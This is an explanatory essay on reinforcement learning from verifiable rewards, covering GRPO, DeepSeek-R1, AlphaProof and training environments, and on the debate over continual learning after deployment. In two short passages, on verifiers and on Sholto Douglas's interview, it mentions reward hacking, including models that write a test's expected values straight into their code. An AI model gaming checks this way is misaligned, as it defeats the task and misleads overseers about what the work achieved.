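# Reinforcement learning in training environments and learning during deployment

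## How models are trained on outcomes and what stops at release

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities are its *weights*. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed when the model is used to generate text by sampling one token after another. If some of the tokens are commands to a computer, the same network can edit files, run programs and fill in forms. Researchers then call it a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

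Developers train a model in stages before releasing it. In one stage, which has grown quickly since late 2024, the model attempts tasks in software, mathematics or office work, an automatic check decides whether each attempt succeeded, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. For most models, these adjustments stop at release, so a model that wrecks a customer's database has the same weights the next day. Some researchers hold that training on tasks before release already counts as learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Others reserve the phrase for a system that keeps learning from what happens when people use it, and a third group thinks learning in use has to follow practice before release. Much of this disagreement depends on what signal each stage of training uses and who or what produces it.

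### Where the training signal comes from

In pretraining, the first stage, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make each token in a very large body of text more likely given the tokens before it. It does this by lowering $-\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained the base model behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Xiaomi pretrained the larger version of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) on 30 trillion tokens and the smaller version on 48 trillion, including images, video and audio.

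In pretraining, a model learns from text written by others, mostly people, though DeepSeek noticed that some of its web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classes pretraining as behaviour cloning, in which the model fits a fixed record of behaviour. That record includes none of the model's own writing, and the model's guesses have no consequence except the correction. Developers usually follow pretraining with a shorter round of supervised fine-tuning, which works the same way on example prompts paired with good responses.

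In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, people compare them, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Nathan Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives the example of a user asking for an explanation of opportunity cost. One answer may be clearer or more complete than another, but no fact about the world settles which is right, so the choice depends on the judge's preference. The judge can also be a model. For the helpfulness part of DeepSeek-R1's training, DeepSeek had an earlier model judge each pair of answers four times and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

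Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. Lambert and colleagues coined the name in *Tulu 3* (2024), where the check was a program that compared the model's answer with a known one or tested whether a response obeyed a stated constraint. For example, if the task is to add up all the prime numbers below 20, the model can reason in any way but must put its final answer in a marked box. A short program reads the box and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the check might run the model's function on a few inputs and compare the results with known values. Lambert's group first considered the name "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards" but chose "verifiable" because many tasks have a reliable check without having one correct answer, as when many different programs pass the same tests.

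| Stage | What the weights move towards | What produces the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token of existing text | Whoever wrote the text |
| Preference training (RLHF) | Answers that a reward model scores highly | People who compared answers, or models standing in for them |
| RLVR | Attempts that pass a check | A program that runs the check, on criteria that people or models wrote |

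In the last row, human judgement enters earlier, when someone decides what the tests should check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a mixed case, rewards based on rubrics, in which the developer breaks the quality of a response into explicit criteria and a language model marks the response on each one. This extends outcome-based training to open-ended work, but the training then depends heavily on the model that does the marking.

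### One step of RLVR

The best-documented update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the reward, and the *verifier* is the program that determines whether the attempt succeeded. A training step on a single task goes as follows.

1. The current model attempts the task $G$ times. Because it draws its tokens at random from its own probabilities, the rollouts differ.
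2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. It then changes the weights so as to raise the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive $A_i$, called the *advantage*, and lower the probability of those in rollouts with a negative one.

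If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. When $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8 \approx 0.433$. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two positive advantages and six negative ones sum to zero.

The same reward can have a larger or smaller effect on the model, depending on how the other responses to the prompt scored. If only one of the eight responses had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If six had succeeded, each would have got +0.58 and the two failures −1.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the advantage as entirely about a response's value relative to other responses to the same prompt. Before GRPO, developers mostly estimated the baseline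 with a second large network, trained separately. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computation that network required.

In its basic form, the rule gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a lucky guess in a successful rollout becomes more likely along with the sound reasoning, and a good idea in a failed one becomes less likely. The method relies on repetition to correct for this, since helpful steps should appear more often in successful rollouts over many tasks and groups.

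Two restraints keep one batch of rollouts from dragging the model too far. In the form that DeepSeek used for R1, the quantity to maximise is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

averaged over tasks. Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the weights now under adjustment, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clipping means that there is nothing further to gain from making a good rollout likelier once this ratio has passed $1+\varepsilon$. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

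The ratio $\rho_i$ matters because the method works best on *on-policy data*, data produced by the same version of the model that is being updated. On-policy rollouts contain the model's own mistakes, at the rate it makes them, and the update acts directly on those. Errors collected from another source may not overlap with them at all. In large runs, developers accept some data that is not fully on-policy to gain speed, because rollouts take very different lengths of time and idle processors cost money. Xiaomi, for example, suspends unfinished rollouts when a training batch is full and resumes them after the weights have changed, so one long rollout can contain tokens from more than one version of the model.

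### Why the model must already be able to succeed sometimes

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. No rollout stands above or below the group, and the task contributes nothing to the update. Exactly the same holds if all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, made this precise. For right-or-wrong rewards, and leaving the clipping and the penalty aside, they proved that the update from one task equals

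$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in weight space that makes the successful rollouts likelier and $\bar{s}_-$ the same for the failed ones. The standard deviation is thus the size of the signal. It peaks at 0.5 for an even split, is 0.433 in the example above, and is zero when the group is unanimous.

If a model solves a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is unanimous, meaning all succeed or all fail, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At one success in twenty, a group of eight gives no signal about 66% of the time; at one in a thousand, about 99%. Bay and Yearick estimated how often this happens using 215,608 mathematics problems that a small open model (Llama-3.1-8B) had attempted 64 times each. Groups of eight would have given no signal on 44% of the problems, and groups of 64 on 17%.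 For 11.2% of the problems, no group size would have helped, because the model had solved them every time or never. The usual remedy, which *DAPO* (2025) introduced as dynamic sampling, is to discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't help with problems the model cannot solve.

So RLVR needs a starting model that earlier stages have already made somewhat competent. DeepSeek's experience fits this, though it is not a clean test. The company first tried the method on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (weights). Their answers grew longer and became repetitive, with no meaningful improvement on competition mathematics. Larger models improved a great deal. But a different 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, also gained from the same kind of training, reaching 22.3% on a contest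 where a conventionally fine-tuned version scored 7.9%. Size alone therefore cannot be the threshold, and what the model has already learned about the subject seems to matter too. DeepSeek credits the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining text with making plausible solutions available for reinforcement learning to select.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to agents

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first widely known model of this type, but OpenAI did not publish how it was trained. DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, and that report is why the method became standard. The central experiment started from a pretrained model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and fixed rules assigned the reward by checking whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on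 the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew longer, and the model began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although it had been shown no examples of either during this stage. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which had further rounds of training, solved 75% of the 2025 contest. That contest was set after the model was trained, so memorised answers are not a good explanation of the gain.

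Within a year other developers had adopted it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that RLVR had become the de facto new major stage of training (quoted on a blog by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025). According to Karpathy, labs used the computing power they had meant for pretraining on long RLVR runs.

DeepSeek-R1 was still a model for solving self-contained problems. It could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because checking the results took too long. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to agents, which are models that act over many steps and see the results as they go. In Zhang and colleagues' formal comparison, an episode of preference training is one prompt and one response $a$, with a single reward $r(a)$. An agent passes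 through states $s_0, s_1, \dots$, observes only part of each, and takes actions $a_t$ that may change the next state. Training maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The model acts in a *training environment*, a resettable software setting with a task, tools and a check. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek had an agent synthesise 1,827 of these environments for general tasks and built others from reported bugs and their fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub. The prompts came from the internet or a generator, not from actual users. Xiaomi's environments for MiMo-V2.6 cover programming, professional office work, visual design and computer security. The office environments contain realistic files and databases, along with local imitations of business software that reproduce the real programs' outputs and error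 messages. Each rollout runs in an isolated sandbox that the system can restore to its starting state.

The scale of training has also grown. Each step of DeepSeek-R1's first experiment used 512 rollouts, while each step for MiMo-V2.6 uses about 25,000 (16 for each of 1,568 tasks), at 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per rollout. The reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million, and during it the model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek ran millions of sandboxes at once. The company left the training algorithm unchanged and attributes essentially all of the improvement to better data and environments. This suggests that a model's gains from this stage depend largely on what the environments contain.

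Verifiers have become more varied as the tasks have. In Xiaomi's security tasks, the model must construct an input that triggers a particular known bug, and the verifier accepts it only if the program crashes in the right way at the right place. An office task may use both a program that inspects database values and a language model that grades the prose. For website design, AI graders compare the rendered pages with one another. These are all called reinforcement learning on outcomes, although a crash is a rather different kind of outcome from an opinion about a web page. Each kind is also vulnerable to different forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward while defeating its purpose.

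### What stops at release, and what carries on

*Deployment* is the period in which a released model does real work for users. A deployed model is usually the same function $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ for everyone, where $\theta$ is the weights and $c$ is the context, meaning all the text and images in the model's input at that moment. The weights stay fixed after release, but the probabilities can still change because they also depend on the context.

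A model can still adapt a good deal after release. If it runs a program and gets an error message, that message is now in its context and makes it more likely to try something else. A user's correction also changes what it does for the rest of the session. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It needs no training step, and its effects end with the session unless something saves them. Many products store notes or past conversations and load them into the context of later sessions. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, on the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert observes that ChatGPT's memory can act a lot like continual learning, since the model can refer back to an earlier correction without any change to its weights. The correction still has to be in the context to have an effect, whereas a change to the weights works without it and affects everyone who uses the model.

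Experience from use can also affect the weights of a later version. DeepSeek asked its employees and outside partners to do routine work with its latest model and, if willing, to send back the sessions. It selected coding sessions that were especially complex or had gone badly, collected reports of failures in other work, and rebuilt these cases as training environments with simulated tools and automatic checks, where the model then practised. This kind of learning from use is indirect. People decide which failures to send and keep, and the update draws on new rollouts in the rebuilt environments. The consequences of the original mistake in the employee's own work don't directly affect the update.

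If a company repeats the cycle often enough, users see a model that keeps getting better. Lambert expects longer reinforcement learning runs to make this normal, because a developer can take an intermediate version from the run, give it its final preference and safety training, and release it. Lambert insists that frequent releases differ from *continual learning*, in which the model's weights change consistently as a result of use. A few companies use production reinforcement learning, which updates weights on rewards drawn from real users' behaviour, but most deployed models are not trained this way.

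### Five questions about "learning from consequences"

People who agree on all the facts so far can still disagree about whether a model "learns from the consequences of its actions", because the phrase combines several conditions. Five questions distinguish these conditions.

1. **Did the model's own action produce the data?** A learner can study a record of other people's attempts, failures included, without finding out what its own attempt would have led to. On-policy data meets this condition in its strictest form. Attempts by an earlier version of the model, or by a different model, meet it loosely or fail to.

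2. **Did the world, and not a human's judgement, settle the outcome?** A program crashes or it does not, whatever anyone thinks of it. A rating is somebody's opinion. Between them lie tests that a person chose and wrote but a machine runs, and verdicts from AI graders that have themselves learned from human ratings, so the answer can be a matter of degree.

3. **Do the weights change?** A model can respond sensibly to a consequence through its context alone. Whether that deserves the name of learning, or whether learning requires a lasting change in the network, is itself in dispute.

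4. **Does it happen where the model is used?** A rehearsal can have real successes and failures in it and still take place somewhere other than the workplace, with other people's files and with a reset button. This condition concerns the setting, and it is separate from whether the outcome was objective.

5. **Does it go on without a set end?** A training run has a last step, which the developer chooses. Learning on the job could also have one, if a company let a model adapt to a new customer for a month and then froze it. In principle a simulated world could supply new situations indefinitely.

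## The view that training environments already teach by consequences

Suppose a model in training has to fix a bug. It edits a file and runs the tests, and two of them fail. It tries a different edit and they pass. Training then reinforces that rollout, although no one told the model which line to change. People who regard RLVR as learning from experience in the full sense think this example has everything such learning requires. The model's own action produced the data, the tests determined the outcome without anyone's opinion of the code, and the weights changed. That meets the first three of the five conditions. On this view, the other two concern only where a system learns and for how long, and a model can learn from a training environment just as a trainee pilot can learn from stalling a simulated aircraft.

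Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, contrasted this kind of training with preference training in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* He argued that people are rather bad at judging which answer is better and tend to favour longer ones. Training on their ratings makes a model's answers more like what people prefer, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at anything difficult. The answer to a mathematics problem or the result of a software test is a much cleaner signal. Even that signal has flaws, since models sometimes find a test's expected values and write them straight into the code. Formal mathematics leaves less room for such tricks, so it is the clearest example of this kind of learning.

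### AlphaProof and the proof checker

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a statement works as a specification and a proof is code that meets it. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A core program called the kernel checks that the function returns what the statement requires. People usually build these functions with *tactics*, short commands that each change what remains to prove. A tactic might introduce $p$ as the smallest prime factor of $n! + 1$, the first step in a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes.

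AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the facts established so far and the goals still open, and an action is one tactic. Lean tries to run the tactic and, if it is valid, produces a new state. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest branch counts. If the parts need three and five further tactics, the total reward is −(1 + 5) = −6. An attempt ends when AlphaProof completes a proof or uses up its computing budget.

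The network had 3 billion parameters. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. The main phase of training needed far more problems than anyone had formalised by hand, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. A scheduler picked a statement and assigned AlphaProof, at random, either to prove or to disprove it. The network proposed tactics and estimated how many steps remained, and a search program used both to decide which sequences of tactics to try in Lean. The system stored completed proofs and disproofs, and the network learned from them to predict the tactic that had worked in each state. The next searches used the improved network.

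One in ten of AlphaProof's training examples still came from human proofs, so it did not learn purely from its own attempts. It also discarded failed attempts before each update, whereas in GRPO a failed rollout makes its own tokens less likely. Failures still influenced what AlphaProof tried next, because the scheduler gave a problem more search time after each failure, up to a cap, and lowered its priority if it stayed unsolved. The scheduler prioritised new problems and those AlphaProof had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, much as GRPO can learn only from groups that contain both successes and failures.

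The kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid under the rules of logic and the proof establishes the statement, regardless of how elegant it is or whether a mathematician would have thought of it. As a last check, AlphaProof ran each finished proof through the standard Lean program and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three usual axioms. The guarantee assumes that the kernel is sound, but it doesn't depend on anybody finding the argument convincing.

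AlphaProof could learn even from mistranslated problems, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that can be proved or disproved. Before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator translated 60% of a set of 50 representative Olympiad problems correctly at the first attempt.

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what a mathematician intended. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language-model agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem behind a major result in quantum complexity theory. The project's team and an author of one of the original papers then audited the main statement and every definition beneath it. People therefore still choose the question and check its wording, even where the kernel alone determines whether the answer is correct.

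At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof proved three of the five that did not involve geometry, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. David Silver co-wrote the AlphaProof paper and, with Richard Sutton, the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". He used AlphaProof as an example in *The Era of Experience* (2025), a talk on the move from human data to experience.

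Formal provers have improved quickly since. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and AxiomProver has also proved an open research conjecture. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares the cost of proofs by three systems, including DeepMind's later AlphaProof Nexus, on six problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By October 2026, all three had proved five of the six. These systems do not all learn the way AlphaProof did, so their results are better evidence for the value of a reliable checker than for any one way of training with it.

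### Does the practice add anything new?

In the 2025 interview, Patel raised a Tsinghua University study which found that a base model, given enough tries, answers questions as well as the same model after reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning may only narrow the model's guesses to the good ones it could already make. Douglas replied that the study probably used little computation for reinforcement learning compared with the amount used to train the base models. Douglas also pointed out that DeepMind's Go and chess programs had gone beyond human knowledge using only a clean reward, and saw nothing in reinforcement learning that would stop a language model from doing the same.

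AlphaProof's training results support Douglas. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, and Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not match this even with vastly more search. If training had merely made existing solutions easier to find, extra search should have let the earlier versions catch up. But AlphaProof is a specialised system, and its main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), so the result may not hold for a short training run on a general language model. The objection is also about how much a model learns. Making successful actions more likely is still learning from consequences, even if the model could already have found those actions by chance.

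### Why the weights might not need to change after release

The second half of the case, about what happens after training, is partly financial. A developer pays for training once and can give the result to every user. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger MiMo-V2.6 model, which would come to $2.60 per user for a million users. If each user's copy had to learn to use spreadsheets during deployment, the cost would recur with every new user.

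Separate weights for each user would also be expensive to run. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when one set of weights generates more than 2,400 sequences at once. One person running a private set could pay over 100 times as much for the same computation. The estimate assumes that each user needs a full set of weights rather than a small add-on to a shared one.

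Patel nevertheless thinks models need to learn on the job. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* accepts that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools such as browsers, but argues that most jobs depend heavily on skills particular to one workplace. Patel's example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. When an AI researcher said that a model could easily be trained for this, Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and nobody will build a training pipeline for every such task in every laboratory. Users can't share the cost of training a skill that only one workplace needs, so the argument from cost also has to claim that the model can pick up local skills by itself within a session.

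Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for that second part in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked why companies spend so much on environments for Excel or Slack if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that Anthropic does not build environments to cover every skill. OpenAI's early model GPT-1 trained on a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor trained on a broad sample of the web and could do things it had never seen in that exact form, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a rough linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course, expanding from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks, and expects models to generalise more as the range widens.

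Amodei concedes that models need far more data than people do, and calls this a puzzle that probably doesn't matter. People are born with many abilities that evolved, while a network starts from random numbers. Amodei therefore places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If that is right, it is a mistake to compare the cost of an environment with a new employee's first month, because that month leaves out what the employee inherited from evolution.

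Programming is Amodei's main example. A new engineer may take six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the code was not a main complaint about Anthropic's own coding agent. Patel objected that code is unusual because so much of what a worker needs is already written down. Amodei took this as evidence that a model can get everything it needs from context when the material is available, but Patel was concerned with jobs where the material is not available.

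Context length also matters. Amodei estimates that a million tokens can hold days of human learning, or weeks at the speed people read. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of useful text a day, a million tokens covers about 33 days, and six months of working days would need nearly four million. Patel said that users already notice models getting worse as contexts grow. Amodei attributed this to serving models at longer context lengths than they were trained on, and called longer contexts an engineering problem.

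Amodei concluded that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning a very large number of AI workers as capable as the best human experts. He added that he did not know for sure and that there might be gaps.

Other writers make the claim more strongly. *When Memories Get Good* holds that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the idea to building aeroplanes, which needed powerful engines and large fixed wings but no flapping. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Lambert argues that continual learning does not matter for the current path of AI progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), makes the more modest claim that models without continual learning could still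 transform the world. That can be true even if they never learn a job as well as a person does.

In the August 2026 essay, Patel replies to all of them with an analogy about students learning the saxophone one after another. Each student plays once, writes notes for the next, and leaves. However good the notes become, no newcomer will play well on the first try, because some of what students learn by practicing cannot be written down.

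### What Anthropic staff expected of 2026

Anthropic's researchers have seen some value in learning after release. Douglas told Patel in 2025 that they would prefer models to learn on the job, and left open whether notes in the context would be enough or the weights would have to change. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Douglas later predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer.

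Amodei's forecast in the February interview was less definite than Douglas's. He saw a good chance of continual learning within a year or two and expected most of the economic value to come without it. Asked when an AI video editor with six months on the job would be as good as a human one, he guessed one to three years, at about even odds. In August 2026 Patel was still writing about continual learning as something to come, which counts against Douglas's date, but the period Amodei gave has not yet ended.

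### Two claims and what would refute them

The case combines two claims, that RLVR is learning from consequences and that RLVR before release, together with in-context learning afterwards, is enough. Someone who admires AlphaProof but agrees with Patel about the macrophages could accept the first and reject the second. The second claim can also be held without the first. Amodei calls the difference between reinforcement learning and pretraining a red herring on this question, so his argument would still hold if RLVR turned out to be a kind of imitation.

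A fairly simple experiment could refute the first claim. Researchers would let a model make its usual attempts but hand out the same number of rewards at random. If it improved as much as a model rewarded for its actual results, the first model could not be learning from the outcomes. The run would have to be long, because early gains can be misleading. Douglas thinks a single example can bring out habits the model already has, such as backtracking and formatting the answer correctly. A failure after release would not refute this claim, since a system can learn from one set of consequences and still be unprepared for another.

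The second claim would be false if skills practised on a wide range of tasks transferred only to similar work, or if context could not hold what a model learns on the job. To test whether context is sufficient, researchers could give two copies of a model the same months of work and the same computing budget, letting one keep notes and updating the weights of the other. If the copy with notes levelled off while the other kept improving, in-context learning would not be an adequate substitute for updating the weights.

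AlphaProof offers some evidence here, because it can keep training when given a hard problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trains on them, updating its weights. Each of its Olympiad proofs took two to three days of this training. On a set of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% without changing its weights when it used 2 TPU-minutes of search per problem, and 43.7% when it used 12 TPU-hours. With the extra training, it solved 58.3%, using 500 TPU-days per problem.

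The last figure took 1,000 times as much computation as the one before it, so changing the weights may not account for all of the improvement. The fixed network had gained about 4.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in search. If that rate had held over another thousandfold increase, search alone would have reached about 56%. The gains might well have slowed sooner. Hubert and colleagues describe the additional problems as intractable for the fixed network, but they gave that network only 12 TPU-hours. Running the fixed network's search for the full 500 TPU-days would show how much of the improvement came from the new weights.

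## The view that only learning in ordinary use counts

Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main methods of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, finds the phrase "continual learning" redundant. People and animals learn while they act throughout their lives, and he thinks it odd to separate learning and working into two phases. On this view, a system learns from the consequences of its actions only if it learns where it works, from whatever happens there, with no set end. Practice before release may help, but it cannot replace learning during use.

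Sutton is now trying to build such a system. In July 2026 he left Keen, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). His new company, Oak Lab, hopes to make an agent that runs on 20 watts (Nichols, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, 2026). Khurram Javed, his co-founder and former student, says that today's memory chips could not even store the trillion-parameter version on 20 watts. The case for the view still rests mostly on argument because no such agent has been finished.

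### Learning from a stream

In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton described experience as a stream of sensation, action and reward that continues throughout life. In his view, intelligence means changing one's actions to get more reward. An agent's knowledge is about which events in the stream follow others and what happens after a given action. Because the stream continues, the agent can keep checking and correcting what it knows.

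Sutton's agent has four parts. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception component identifies the agent's situation, and a transition model predicts what each action will lead to. The value function lets the agent learn long before the final outcome. In Sutton's chess example, capturing a piece raises the player's estimate of winning, which immediately reinforces the move. When Patel asked about someone founding a company, with a payoff ten years away, Sutton similarly said that any rise in the expected payoff reinforces the step that caused it. GRPO in its basic form has no value function, so it can reinforce actions only after the rollout ends.

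The transition model learns from everything the agent observes, and reward is only a small part of that. In RLVR, by contrast, the GRPO update does not directly train the model to predict the error messages and file contents it reads in a training environment, although they affect what it does next in that rollout.

Sutton's best-known complaint is that a language model does not change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that one can ask a model how a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it would not adjust if the user replied differently. Patel then suggested that pretraining already works this way, since the model predicts the next token and is adjusted to reduce its error. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should output, not how the world will respond. Pretraining text does contain replies as well as remarks, so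 a model learns something about how people respond, though from other people's conversations.

When Sutton says that a model doesn't change, he means that it doesn't change lastingly. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since a model that gets an unexpected error will often try something else. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interviewer brought up memories and in-context learning, and Sutton replied that the weights never change. Javed explained more precisely that new context changes the model's state, and the model responds to that state as it has already learned to.

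Sutton has not always required learning to change a model's weights. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Silver define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that adapts its behaviour through trial and error, and a footnote allows the adaptation to happen "by any means", including in context. By that definition, a model with frozen weights and a long enough memory could qualify. Sutton's disagreement with Amodei would then be about how much a context can hold and for how long, which is easier to investigate than the meaning of "learning".

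An agent can learn in ordinary use without starting from nothing. Javed has no objection to pretraining or further training before release, and says the big disagreement is only about what happens after release. Sutton is warier. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods that rely on computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. He would rather have one agent learn about the world and then copy it, so that each copy continues from what the original had learned.

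### Why Sutton treats mathematics as different

A theorem prover trained in Lean is an awkward case for Sutton's view because it has a goal, a reward and its own attempts to learn from. Patel asked why the training that took models to a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad could not extend to other fields. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is computation, "more like standard planning", whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of acting in the empirical world.

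Planning here means looking ahead with a model of what each action does. Let $P(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In Lean, running a tactic produces the next state, and running it again from the same state produces the same result, so nobody has to estimate $P$. An agent negotiating with a supplier has no such program, so it has to estimate $P$ from how suppliers have behaved, and the estimate may be wrong for this supplier.

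This is a good reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to negotiation, but a weaker reason to deny that AlphaProof learned from consequences. Lean's rules specify what a tactic does but not which tactics will lead to a proof, and AlphaProof learned much of that from its own attempts. Sutton also praises AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which he says "just went from experience" without human knowledge. The rules of Go are as fixed as Lean's, so if AlphaZero learned from experience, it is hard to see why AlphaProof did not.

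Software lies somewhere between mathematics and negotiation. A sandbox can often reproduce a program's behaviour exactly, because that behaviour follows from the code and the machine it runs on. But whether the customer wanted the program to behave that way depends on the customer.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton thinks learning can never stop mainly because of the *big world hypothesis*. Javed gave an early version in a talk reported by Amii (2023), a machine intelligence institute in Alberta. He said that for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or value function. Javed and Sutton published the idea as a short paper in 2024.

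Sutton considers the hypothesis obvious because the world contains other agents. Javed adds that even the two largest AI systems in the world could not model each other, since each would be as complex as the other. Any agent must therefore rely on severe approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so it has to change when the agent moves.

A toy example shows why this holds even if the world stays the same. Suppose the true relation between two quantities is $y = x^2$, but the agent can store only a single number $w$ and predicts $y = wx$. The best $w$ is about 1 near $x = 1$ and about 10 near $x = 10$. At $x = 10$, an agent still using $w = 1$ would predict 10 instead of 100. An agent with room for the whole curve could learn it once and stop, but this agent has to keep adjusting $w$ as it moves along the curve, even though the curve never changes.

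*The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 paper by Lewandowski and colleagues, describes a setting in which even larger models never have enough capacity. The agent in this setting is part of the environment, and this constrains it however much capacity it has.

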